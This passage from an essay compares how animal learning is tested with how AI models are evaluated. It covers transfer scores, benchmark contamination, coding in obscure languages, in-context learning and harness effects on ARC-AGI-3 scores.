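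Playing a command from a tape recorder changes the sound and removes the speaker's mouth movements. Higaki, Faragó and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes in *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words*. Seventeen pet dogs had each learned to perform three actions, such as lying down or spinning, on their owner's spoken command, without gestures. The owner sat still and either spoke the word, played a recording of it through a loudspeaker, or pressed a "talking button", a type of device marketed for teaching pets to communicate. In some trials the owner also mouthed the word in time with the recording.

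The dogs were almost flawless with the live voice, worse with the loudspeaker and worst with the button. Mouthing the word made no significant difference. The statistical model's estimated odds of success were about 7.6 times as high with the live voice as with the loudspeaker, and about 116 times as high as with the button. At those odds, a dog that obeyed the live voice 95% of the time would obey the loudspeaker about 71% of the time and the button about 14%. The button lost much of the sound that the loudspeaker kept, especially above 5,000 Hz. Higaki and colleagues point out that people may not notice such losses in ordinary speech, so an owner could press the button and believe that the dog was ignoring a word it knew. A person listing the features that an animal might depend on can easily omit one that matters to it.

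Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. *Domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) are sensitive to the correlation between pitch and timbre in human speech* describes an experiment in which experimenters electronically altered a woman's voice. Dogs made fewer correct responses to "come here", "lay down" and "sit" when the experimenters lowered only the pitch, or changed only the timbre to that of a speaker with a longer vocal tract. When they changed both, producing a synthetic male voice, the dogs responded almost as well as they had to the original. Low pitch and a long vocal tract normally go together, so a voice with only one of them is odd. Someone who had tested the two changes only separately might have concluded that the dogs could not understand a man.

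Performance can also depend on whether anyone is watching. Schwab and Huber, in *Obey or Not Obey*, had owners tell 16 dogs to lie down and then observed each dog for a minute. The dogs stayed down most often, or for longest, when the owner watched them, and less when the owner read a book, watched television, turned away or left the room. They may have understood the command and also learned that an owner who isn't looking seldom enforces it, so the result doesn't show that they failed to understand.

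Shaw and Riley's own experiment shows that a dog can obey without anyone there. They mounted a loudspeaker, a camera and a treat dispenser on a stand at about human eye level and let 20 dogs, most of them highly trained, get used to it. While they did, the machine rewarded them for obeying recordings of their owners. It then called each dog over and gave two commands. At least 16 of the 20 dogs completed the sequence in every condition, including when they were alone in the room, although they responded faster to their owners in person. But each dog received its two commands in the same order every time, so it could have succeeded by doing one act at the first sound and the other at the second, without telling the words apart.

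The evidence from soundboards, which are sets of buttons that play recorded words, has a similar gap. In *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses*, Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024) conclude that dogs respond appropriately to these words even without the owner's body language. Higaki and colleagues object that the buttons never changed position during the experiment, so the dogs might have responded to where someone pressed. Shuffling the order of the commands in one experiment and the positions of the buttons in the other would remove both doubts.

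### Obedience in an unfamiliar room

Braem and Mills also tested the effect of place. They taught 12 dogs to jump onto a low platform at the word "uff", which none of the dogs knew, and paired this with a command each dog had already learned, usually "down". The trainer wore similar clothes at every session, kept her hands behind her back and looked straight ahead. Once a dog responded reliably, she took it to an unfamiliar room of similar size and layout.

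The dogs gave significantly fewer correct responses to "Uff" in the new room (p = 0.013, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 13 times in 1,000 if the room had no effect). Correct responses to the known command, given on its own, did not drop significantly. With so few dogs, a small drop could have gone undetected, but the contrast suggests that a response can depend on the room at first and later stop depending on it.

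Even in the training room, the dogs did worse with both the old command and the new one when the trainer said an irrelevant word, "Banane" (German for "banana"), just before the command. However, Braem and Mills mention a 1931 report of dogs that picked out a German command from a Greek song. McGowan (2025), in *All Ears*, describes research from the universities of Lincoln, Sussex and Jean Monnet suggesting that dogs can pick out relevant words from monotonous speech that isn't addressed to them.

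The dogs may have kept responding to the old commands after the move because they had practised them more, or because they had practised in more places. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters for deciding how to train a dog, and for understanding how a trick might turn into something more general.

### Pigeons and the transfer score

Research with pigeons has separated the effects of variety and practice. In *Same/Different Abstract-Concept Learning by Pigeons* (2006), Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright showed birds one picture above another. After pecking the upper picture, a bird had to peck the lower one if the two were the same, or a white rectangle if they were different. A bird that guessed would be right half the time.

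Katz and Wright started birds on 8 training pictures, gradually increased the number to 1,024, and tested the birds on pictures they had never seen. Accuracy on the new pictures was 51.3% after training with 8 pictures, about what guessing would give, and 84.6% after training with 1,024, about as good as on the familiar pictures. They ruled out longer training as the reason for the improvement by comparing these birds with control birds that kept to a fixed set of pictures.

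Success on new cases without further training on them is called transfer, and a simple ratio describes how much of it there is:

transfer score = (accuracy on new cases − chance) / (accuracy on trained cases − chance).

A learner's score is its advantage over chance on new cases divided by its advantage over chance on trained cases, where chance is the accuracy it would reach by guessing. A score of 0 means none of the advantage gained in training carries over, and 1 means all of it does. If a learner gets 90% right on trained cases and chance is 50%, then 60% on new cases gives (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25, while 86% gives 36 / 40 = 0.9. A pigeon that got 85% on its 8 training pictures and 51.3% on new ones would score about 0.04. By the end of the experiment, the score was close to 1.

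Variety may have helped because it increased the number of possible pairs. Eight pictures make only 64 ordered pairs, so a bird could learn what to do for each one. With 1,024 pictures there are more than a million, and comparing the two pictures becomes much easier than memorising every pair. But a new picture may also be more likely to resemble a familiar one when the bird has seen a thousand, so ordinary generalisation could account for part of the gain. Testing with pictures chosen to look unlike any in the training set would help to separate the two explanations.

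A low score after narrow training does not show what the species can learn. On the same task, the same kind of bird seemed to memorise the pictures when trained on 8 of them, but seemed to judge sameness in general when trained on 1,024. The dog's owner therefore has reason to vary rooms, handlers and postures before deciding that the dog cannot learn the word itself.

Suppose a bird gets 12 of 20 new cases right, or 60%. A guessing bird would do at least that well about one time in four, so this result could easily be luck. With 120 right out of 200, the chance falls to about 3 in 1,000. If the experimenter rewards correct answers during the test, the bird may also be learning as it goes, so only its first response to each new picture strictly tests transfer.

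Scores above 1 are also possible. Higaki and colleagues studied nine "gifted" dogs, rare animals that learn the names of many toys, and had owners teach them new names only through a loudspeaker. The dogs later fetched the right toy 53% of the time when the loudspeaker named it and 65% when the owner did. Guessing among the ten toys would be right 10% of the time, so the transfer score is (65 − 10) / (53 − 10), or about 1.3. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but if it is real, the most likely reason is that the live voice was clearer than the sound the dogs had trained on. A high transfer score may therefore simply mean that the new conditions are easier.

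### Contamination and altered problems

With a language model, an evaluator can rarely complete the first step of the procedure, listing all the features present in training, because the training text is too long to read. In the worst case, the text includes the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. It resembles the mistake with Hans's keeper, since the answer reaches the learner by a route the tester has overlooked.

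SWE-bench Verified shows how much this can matter. In this benchmark, models repair real faults from software projects, and automatic tests check each repair. It was a standard measure of coding ability for some time, but on 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as one, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

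OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or roughly one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These problems were not a random sample, so little can be inferred from this rate about the rest. Contamination can raise a model's score by letting it pass with a memorized repair, while a faulty test can lower the score by rejecting a correct repair that the model worked out. When a problem has both faults, a memorized copy of the original repair may pass a test that wrongly rejects other good repairs.

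When test questions have contaminated a model's training data, the model may still have the ability they test, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may also know the subject. But success on those questions no longer shows whether the model has the ability or remembers the answers, so the evaluator needs questions the model could not answer from memory alone. The evaluator can write new problems after the model's training has ended, or change the names, numbers or wording of old ones while keeping the method of solution.

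For problems with open-ended answers, chance accuracy is close to zero, so the transfer score is about equal to accuracy on the reworded problems divided by accuracy on the published ones. A model that solves 90% of published problems and 45% of reworded ones would score 0.5. Before attributing the gap to memorization, the evaluator should give both versions to people who have seen neither. If they also find the reworded problems harder, some of the model's drop comes from the added difficulty.

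Voudouris and colleagues describe neural networks that could identify common objects about as well as people, and sometimes better. The networks' accuracy collapsed when images were changed too slightly for a person to notice. These changes revealed that, unexpectedly, the networks had relied mostly on superficial features such as textures and patterns. In ordinary photographs these features appear with the object, much as a questioner's nod came with the right number of taps.

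Changing a rule can do the same for programming. Python, a widely used language, numbers the first item in a list 0. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models were told to write Python as if the first item were number 1, as it is in some other languages. Many models kept to the usual numbering. The change is tiny for anyone who understands what the numbering is for, and the models had seen both conventions in training, but writing in Python seems to have triggered the habit of counting from 0.

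### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Han and colleagues changed the programming language but kept the problem the same. They chose simple tasks that models solve easily in Python and Java, then asked models to solve them in two obscure languages. One, often called BF, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. The other, Befunge, places the program on a two-dimensional grid, where it can run in any direction. Both can express any algorithm that Python can, given enough time and memory. The instructions included the full rules and worked examples, so a model did not need to know either language beforehand.

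The tasks in BF were to print a two-letter word, copy a string of five characters and sort a list of five items. In Befunge they were to print a two-letter word, calculate a factorial and list Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The table gives the results for three of the six models. For the printing tasks, it gives results from the version with ten examples in the instructions.

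| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF: print two letters | 10% | 13% | 65% |
| BF: copy five characters | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BF: sort five items | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print two letters | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all six models and every task, accuracy averaged about 12% in BF and 29% in Befunge. Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is tied to the forms in which they encountered it. They suggest that o1 did best in BF because it was trained extensively on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning.

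The results vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. If o1 could do all these tasks perfectly in Python, its transfer score from Python to BF would be 0.95 for copying and 0.01 for sorting, so whether o1 "can transfer to BF" depends on the task. More examples also helped some models a great deal. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a model built for programming, went from 8% to 94% on printing in Befunge when the number of examples rose from one to ten. How quickly a learner picks up a new task from examples is a separate measurement, but the jump shows that a model that fails with one example may succeed with ten.

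It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from the algorithm and how much from BF itself. A BF program has to build each letter's numerical code by adding and subtracting, and the language has no named variables to help the programmer keep track of values. A person who sorts lists in Python every day might need hours to write a sort in BF. To separate the two difficulties, an evaluator could ask a model to describe the sorting method step by step in English, and then to write short BF programs that don't involve sorting. A model that could do both but not combine them would have a different weakness from one that could not write BF at all.

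All six models date from 2024, and language models have since become much better programmers, so the experiment is evidence only about those six. Researchers could use the same design to test newer models, provided the training data still includes few programs in the two languages.

### Tests that hide an ability

When a learner's performance drops after a change, it may lack the ability, or the change may have added an unrelated difficulty. The second was true of the dogs that seemed to lack object permanence because a moving container distracted them. The experimenter left the reward behind the screen and then showed the dog the empty container, so the right response was to look behind the screen. Voudouris and colleagues cite a study by Müller and colleagues (2014), which found that using such a container lowered dogs' performance even in visible displacement tasks, where the dog can see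 the object go to its hiding place. Like Pfungst, the investigators changed one incidental feature and found that performance depended on it, but this time the result supported the animal's having the ability.

Language models had a similar handicap in arithmetic with large numbers, because the digits do not always reach the model separately. Suppose a model receives 1234 as "123" and "4", but 567 as a single unit. To add them by the usual method, it has to line up the 4 with the 7, but the 7 is not a separate unit.

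Performance also depends on how the question is asked. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank (2024) used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they asked a model which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can favour grammatical sentences without being good at answering such questions, as many people do.

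Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

Some models need more processing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit in them. After a few repetitions its leading answer was "jars", which makes no sense, and after a few more it was "glow sticks", which was correct. An evaluator who allowed only the shorter time would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't complete the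 sentence correctly.

If we excused every failure this way, no test could count against an ability. For Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The container meets both conditions, because it made dogs do worse and keeping track of a hidden toy is a separate ability from ignoring a box.

A dispute over analogies shows how hard the second condition can be to apply. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave language models puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ, and found that the models could match or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the test with the alphabet in a different order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that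 a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without a programming tool. People must also keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

The reply is a good one if the question is whether the models can spot that one letter has moved on by two places, because counting is then a separate demand. But if the question is whether they can use that relation wherever it applies, keeping one's place in an unfamiliar order is part of the task, and the models' success did depend on the familiar alphabet. An evaluator can narrow the disagreement by testing counting separately, with questions such as which letter comes two places after M in the new order. If a model fails those questions, the puzzles were not a fair test of analogy for it, but if it answers them correctly and still fails the puzzles, counting does not explain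 the failure.

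## Measuring how fast a new skill is learned

Suppose the owner of the dog that sits, stays and begs now teaches it to spin in a circle. If the dog has learned three separate tricks, they don't help it learn to spin, which starts from a different posture, so it should need about as many lessons as a similar dog that knows no commands. If it has worked out that people use sounds to request actions, it should learn "spin" faster than the untrained dog, and the next command faster still.

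Testing whether training has made a dog a faster learner requires an untrained dog for comparison, because some commands are easier than others. If the trained dog took 40 lessons to learn "sit" and then 10 to learn "spin", but the untrained dog learns "spin" in 12, the drop from 40 to 10 is mostly because "spin" is easier. The trained dog may also have picked up habits that help in any lesson, such as watching the trainer and staying calm around food. To allow for this, the owner could give the untrained dog the same hours with the trainer and the same number of treats, without teaching it any commands.

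A single new command might happen to suit one of the dogs, so a long series of new problems gives a better estimate. In the 1940s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow ran a series long enough to show that his subjects learned new problems faster as they went on.

### Harlow's learning sets

In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harlow tested eight rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects on a tray. Each object covered a small well, and only one well held food. The monkey moved one object and ate the food if it had chosen correctly. Throughout a problem, the food stayed under the same object, but the objects swapped sides unpredictably. Harlow then began a new problem with two new objects, and the monkey had to start again.

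Harlow gave the monkeys 344 of these problems. They had 50 trials on each of the first 32, six on each of the next 200, and an average of nine on each of the last 112, for a total of about 3,800 trials per monkey. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that they got 52% of second trials right on the first eight problems and over 90% on the last 112. At first they learned each problem gradually, but by the end they did nearly all their learning between the first trial and the second. Harlow called this change the formation of a learning set, in which an animal gets better at learning new problems by learning many of the same kind.

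Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, reports that second-trial accuracy rises from about 65% to about 98% after some 60 problems. Medin also describes a large improvement, but with a lower starting point and a slower rise.

The second trial matters most because it is the earliest point at which a monkey can know the right answer. On the first trial it can only guess, since nothing about a new object shows whether there is food under it. If it finds food, the object it chose is the right one, and if the well is empty, the other object is. A monkey that makes full use of this result will get every second trial right, while one that learns by slow conditioning will still be close to 50%.

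Later trials separate the two less well, because slow conditioning has had time to work. *Going back to “basics”* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that Harlow's monkeys were already choosing correctly somewhat more than 80% of the time by the sixth trial on problems 9 to 16. Someone who looked only at sixth trials would have seen a modest improvement over the rest of the experiment and missed most of the change.

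We can use second-trial accuracy to estimate how often a monkey used the result of the first trial. If it uses that result on a fraction u of problems and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right, its accuracy is a = u + (1 − u)/2, so u = 2a − 1. Harlow's monkeys improved from 52% accuracy to at least 90%, so by this estimate they went from using the first result on 4% of problems to using it on at least 80%.

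More recent data show the same pattern. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, three monkeys scored between 50% and 53% on their first attempt at each problem, which is no better than guessing, and between 80% and 92% on their second.

The monkeys weren't just getting used to the apparatus, because experimenters normally give them plenty of practice at moving objects for food before the problems begin. The problems also didn't share a solution such as "choose the red one", since a feature that went with food in one problem might not do so in the next. Remembered responses to 344 pairs of objects therefore cannot explain why a monkey would solve a new pair after one trial.

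The monkeys may well have had such a store too. Harlow doubted that they could still remember the early problems, and thought they had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem" instead of hundreds of separate habits. But later research that Medin reviews found that monkeys remembered particular objects extremely well. Four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs still chose correctly about 90% of the time after gaps of 30 to 210 days. A learner can have many separate responses and also be able to learn new ones quickly.

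### How far one rule reaches

People who play down Harlow's result usually say that the monkeys learned a single rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", in which the monkey chooses the same object again if it had food under it and switches to the other if it didn't. This rule solves all 344 problems from the second trial onwards. It looks like another trick, except that its cue is the outcome of the previous choice, whatever the objects look like.

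The rule works for any choice between two things when one is always right. It is less useful with three objects, because a monkey that has chosen wrongly still has to guess between the other two. It would not help a monkey learn to lift a latch or obey a spoken word. So the experiment shows that the monkeys became much faster at learning one kind of problem, but gives little reason to expect them to learn other kinds faster.

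Reversal problems test whether a monkey has learned the full rule. Once the monkey has learned where the food is, the experimenter moves it to the other object. A monkey with the full rule switches after one failure. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues note that Harlow's monkeys eventually did this almost every time, and did consistently better on reversals than on the original problems. But Medin concludes from several studies of primates that practice on ordinary problems transfers only partly to reversals. Chimpanzees came closer to having the full rule. After repeated reversals of a single pair of objects, they solved new pairs efficiently from the second trial.

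Even "win-stay, lose-shift" may be two habits that look like one rule. *Win-stay and win-shift lever-press strategies in an appetitively reinforced task for rats* reports that rats learned to change levers after a failure faster than they learned to stay with a lever after a success, and never became as accurate at staying. Medin describes experiments in which monkeys also found "win-stay" hard. Each problem had only two trials, and different groups had to learn to stay or shift after food, or to stay or shift after no food. Staying after food was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments the monkeys did not learn it. If food simply strengthened the choice that produced it, we would expect staying after food to be easier. The monkeys seem to have used food partly as information, and in other experiments a marble served as a signal just as well as food did.

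*Structure learning in action* interprets Harlow's monkeys more generously, as having learned the structure of the task, that one object earns a reward and the other does not. An experiment in Medin's review casts doubt on this. After the first trial, the experimenters replaced one of the two objects with a new one. Experienced monkeys were right on 85% of second trials when the experimenters replaced the object the monkey had not chosen, but did no better than chance when they replaced the chosen one. A monkey that knew one of the two objects must hide food could have found nothing under its first choice and worked out that the food was under the other. These monkeys had apparently learned only about the object they touched. In a later experiment, monkeys did slowly learn to use the unchosen object.

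Medin proposed that a monkey may "learn what to expect" instead of learning how to learn, which would explain its improvement without an abstract rule. A monkey facing a new problem can respond to either object or to either side of the tray. Experience with earlier problems makes it expect food from objects in general, so both new objects attract more attention than the left or right side. Neither object has an advantage at first, but once the monkey has found food under one, a small difference in expectation can decide the next choice. A computer simulation of this theory reproduced the typical improvement across problems and a pattern of errors much like that of real monkeys.

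This account and a learned rule both predict quick success on new pairs, so the speed of learning alone can't show which is correct. On either explanation, the monkeys had gained more than a collection of responses to particular objects.

The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. According to Medin, monkeys that had 2,000 trials on six pairs did no better on new problems than monkeys with no such training. Another group had 216 problems that used only four objects, in every pairing, with each object sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These monkeys immediately did very well on new objects. The first group could succeed with fixed preferences, whereas the second had to keep checking which object was right. An owner who wants a dog to learn new commands quickly might do better to vary what it has to learn than to keep drilling "sit".

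### The same test with dogs, wolves and rats

Rivas-Blanco and colleagues gave a version of Harlow's task to 22 dogs and 17 wolves, all hand-raised in similar conditions. One experimenter hid meat under one of two objects and smeared food on the other, so that the animal could not choose by smell alone. She then stood with her back to the animal, while the experimenter holding it looked down or shut her eyes, to avoid giving the kind of unintended cues that Clever Hans had followed. An animal moved on to a new pair of objects once it had chosen correctly in nine of the ten trials in a session.

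Both species improved. The dogs that completed 15 pairs took about 43 sessions on average and the wolves about 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the fifteenth pair, accuracy in an animal's first session with the objects started at chance and rose to about 75%. Harlow's monkeys did far better, getting nearly every second trial right, but they worked through 344 problems. After about 15, they were not obviously doing better than the dogs.

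Six of the 22 dogs eventually met a stricter standard, which required at least nine of ten trials right in the first session on four out of five consecutive pairs. The first trial with each pair is a guess, so a dog that guessed wrong had to get the other nine right. A dog choosing at random would get at least nine right in about 1% of sessions. These six dogs had become very quick learners of this kind of problem after an average of about 33 pairs. Some of the others left the study for unrelated reasons, so six out of 22 is not a measure of how many dogs could meet the standard.

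Comparing how fast different species learn is risky. Zentall describes rats that, after 78 problems with objects, had improved to only about 75% correct on the second to tenth trials, which makes them look much duller than monkeys. When other researchers used smells instead, the rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys.

### Training that leads to untrained behaviour

A learning set shortens training. Sometimes an animal does the right thing on the first attempt, with no training on that particular act, which looks like stronger evidence of a general ability.

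Rico was a border collie who knew the names of about 200 toys and other objects. In *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) put one unfamiliar toy among seven familiar ones in another room, and Rico's owner asked for it with a word he had never heard. He brought the new toy in 7 of 10 sessions, whereas picking at random would have succeeded only once or twice. Four weeks later, he brought the right toy in 3 of 6 tests, choosing from a mix of familiar toys and others he had never seen. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that he had matched the new word to the new toy by ruling out the toys whose names he knew, and had remembered the match.

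Critics replied that Rico might have liked new things. He also had to fetch familiar toys while the new one was there, which counts against the idea that he always grabbed the newest object, but he might still have followed that preference when he heard a word he didn't know. A better control is to measure how often a dog takes the new toy when nobody has used a new word.

The evidence that Rico remembered the names is weaker. Griebel and Oller (2012), in *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, repeated the procedure with Bailey, who knew 117 toys. She passed both of Rico's tests, but failed repeatedly when she had to choose between two newly named toys that she had already fetched correctly. She could not find the right one by ruling out familiar toys, because neither toy had an older name. Rico's results show that he could match an unknown word to an unknown toy, but because he never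 took this last test, it is uncertain whether he learned a word in one trial.

"Do as I do" training teaches a dog to copy a person. The owner performs an act that the dog already does on command, such as turning in a circle, then says "Do it!" and rewards the dog for doing the same. After the dog has practiced with several familiar acts, the owner demonstrates a new one. In *Reproducing human actions and action sequences*, Topál, Byrne and colleagues (2006) trained an assistance dog called Philip with nine acts. They found that he could also copy new sequences, such as moving a bottle from one place to another.

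Fugazza and Miklósi (2014), in *Deferred imitation and declarative memory in domestic dogs*, trained eight dogs this way and made them wait before copying. The dogs could typically reproduce a familiar act after up to ten minutes and a new one after about one minute. To check that the dogs were copying the act, and not just handling in their own way an object the demonstration had drawn their attention to, the researchers demonstrated two different ways of acting on the same object. The dogs tended to use the one they had seen. The study also included a condition with no demonstration.

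The same two researchers compared the method with clicker training in *Should old dog trainers learn new tricks?* (2014). They found no clear difference for simple acts, but "do as I do" worked better for complex acts and sequences of two acts. This kind of result bears most directly on speed, because a dog that can copy has a way to learn many acts it has never practised. But the dog can copy only what its body allows, and a "new" act may consist of familiar movements aimed at a new object.

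*The Creative Porpoise* (Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly, 1969) describes training two rough-toothed porpoises in Hawaii to produce new behaviour. The trainers rewarded a different act in each session, so repeating an earlier success brought no reward. For about 15 sessions the second animal, Hou, made little progress and often repeated old acts. Then Hou produced four new types of behaviour in a single session. Some of what the two porpoises did was not previously known in their species.

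Rewards may have made Hou's behaviour more variable, which would have produced more new acts even if Hou had not grasped what the trainers wanted. In *Variability Is an Operant*, Page and Neuringer (1985) rewarded pigeons for a series of eight pecks on two keys only if it differed from each of their last 50 series, and the pigeons succeeded. There are 256 possible series, so a bird that pecked at random would qualify about 82% of the time without remembering anything. Random pecking on two keys is much simpler than a porpoise's leaps, and a gradual increase in variability does not easily explain why Hou changed so suddenly. But the porpoise experiment cannot rule out greater variability as the explanation, because it used only two animals and the trainers had to judge on the spot what counted as new.

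All these animals behaved as if they had learned a response to a relation. Harlow's monkeys responded to whether a choice had just been rewarded, Rico to a toy's lack of a name, the copying dogs to whatever a person had done, and perhaps Hou to how an act differed from earlier ones. Such a response still comes from training and has a cue, but it applies more widely than the response to "sit" because the relation can hold between things the animal has never met. How general the response is depends on how many situations contain the relation, and by this standard copying is much more general than "win-stay, lose-shift".

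### Learning from a prompt

A language model can learn in two ways. Training changes its weights slowly, usually with enormous numbers of examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model uses examples or instructions in its input to do a task. For example, given three product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and a fourth with no label, the model continues the pattern by labelling the fourth. In a new conversation without those examples, the model retains nothing it learned from them unless some software has stored it.

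Long training produces a learner that can make use of one or two examples, roughly as Harlow's 344 problems prepared his animals to usually choose correctly on the second trial of a new problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) brought this ability to wide attention with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. Researchers have argued since then about whether a model learns anything from the examples or only uses them to select among skills it already has.

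In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the second view. They gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". Across 12 models, performance was barely worse than with correct labels. The models could not have learned what "positive" meant from the random labels. The examples apparently helped by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format, after which the models did a task they could already do.

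In a later experiment, reported in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that every good review was "negative" and every bad one "positive". Small models mostly ignored the swap and answered as their training had taught them, while large models tended to follow it. The large models had learned something from the examples that contradicted their training, although a defender of the selection view could say that "give the opposite answer" was also a skill they already had.

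Mathematics offers a cleaner test because an experimenter can generate problems that no model could have stored. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained small networks of the kind used in language models to predict the results of an unknown linear function. Each input listed some numbers with their results, followed by a new number whose result the network had to predict. The trained networks could do this for functions not seen in training, about as accurately as the standard statistical method. Because there are infinitely many such functions, the networks could not have picked the right one from a stored list. They had learned a method for working out the function from examples.

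So the dispute partly depends on what counts as "new". The network learned a new function from its input by selecting an old procedure for learning functions, just as an experienced monkey used an old procedure to learn which new object hid the food. Experiments on small networks trained on linear functions can't show whether a model can learn something that none of its procedures fits.

Learning a little-known language is closer to ordinary life. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested how well models could translate Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, when given a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in the input. Models did much better with these materials, and they were learning something they could not have known beforehand. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar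 Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that almost all the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the grammatical explanations.

An evaluator can adapt Harlow's design to any model by inventing an arbitrary rule after training has ended, giving the model one, two, five and ten examples of it, and plotting accuracy against the number of examples. The evaluator then repeats the test with the same examples but with their answers shuffled. If accuracy rises equally in both tests, the examples are only helping the model recognise what kind of task it faces. If accuracy rises only when the answers are correct, the model is using the information in them. Han and colleagues' coding model improved greatly with ten examples of printing in Befunge, but the test included no shuffled examples, so it is unclear whether the model learned the language or only recognised what sort of program to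 write.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. This definition led to the ARC benchmarks, which the non-profit ARC Prize now runs. In the first two versions, a solver had to work out the rule of a visual puzzle from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting "on the fly to novel interactive environments".

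An environment is a small game with no instructions. The player sees a coloured grid, has a few actions, and must discover what the actions do, what the aim is and how to reach it. A player might press "up" and see a blue block move, find that a wall stops it, and notice that touching a yellow square changes the block's shape. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. People can solve all the environments. ARC Prize also compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people take, so trying everything until something works earns little credit.

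Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, published at the benchmark's launch in March and revised in April, reported a score of 0.50% for the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model had scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000.

On the same day Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory during a test. A long game produces more text than a model can usefully keep in its input, so some of the text has to be dropped. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, manages the text with features that OpenAI designed.

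Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) reports the higher score and adds that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels, taking an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so figures quoted on launch day need checking against the current ones. Live Science still called Astra's scores record-breaking after news broke in late September that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of the next version.

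The gap of 37.2 percentage points shows that a score on this test depends on both the model and the harness. The fairer figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models is therefore 62.7%, since those companies cannot use OpenAI's harness. The gap does not show that OpenAI's software, rather than Astra, solved the games. A person who plays with a notebook is still the one playing, even though they might do much worse without it.

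How much credit Astra deserves for the extra points depends on whether deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game. If it is a separate demand, the Standard harness may hide some of Astra's ability, as a moving container hid dogs' ability to keep track of food. If it is part of learning, the OpenAI harness supplies some of the ability being measured, and its design counts among the "priors" in Chollet's formula. The credit also depends on whether engineers adjusted the harness to suit games like these. This could be checked by running several models with both harnesses on games designed after the software was written. The memory would seem generally useful if the gain carried over to very different tasks, but a gain only on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest preparation for the test.

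Other harnesses may have large effects too. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch report, states that Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with software that supervised the model and managed its memory. The comparison is sound only if both figures came from the same environments.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months could have happened because models became much better at learning unfamiliar things, or because developers trained them on many games of this type, which would give them a learning set in Harlow's sense. A model with a learning set for small puzzle games would still learn each new game for itself, and quickly, but it might be no faster at learning a new job. ARC Prize warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because its closed, predictable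 puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

### The "frozen skills" objection

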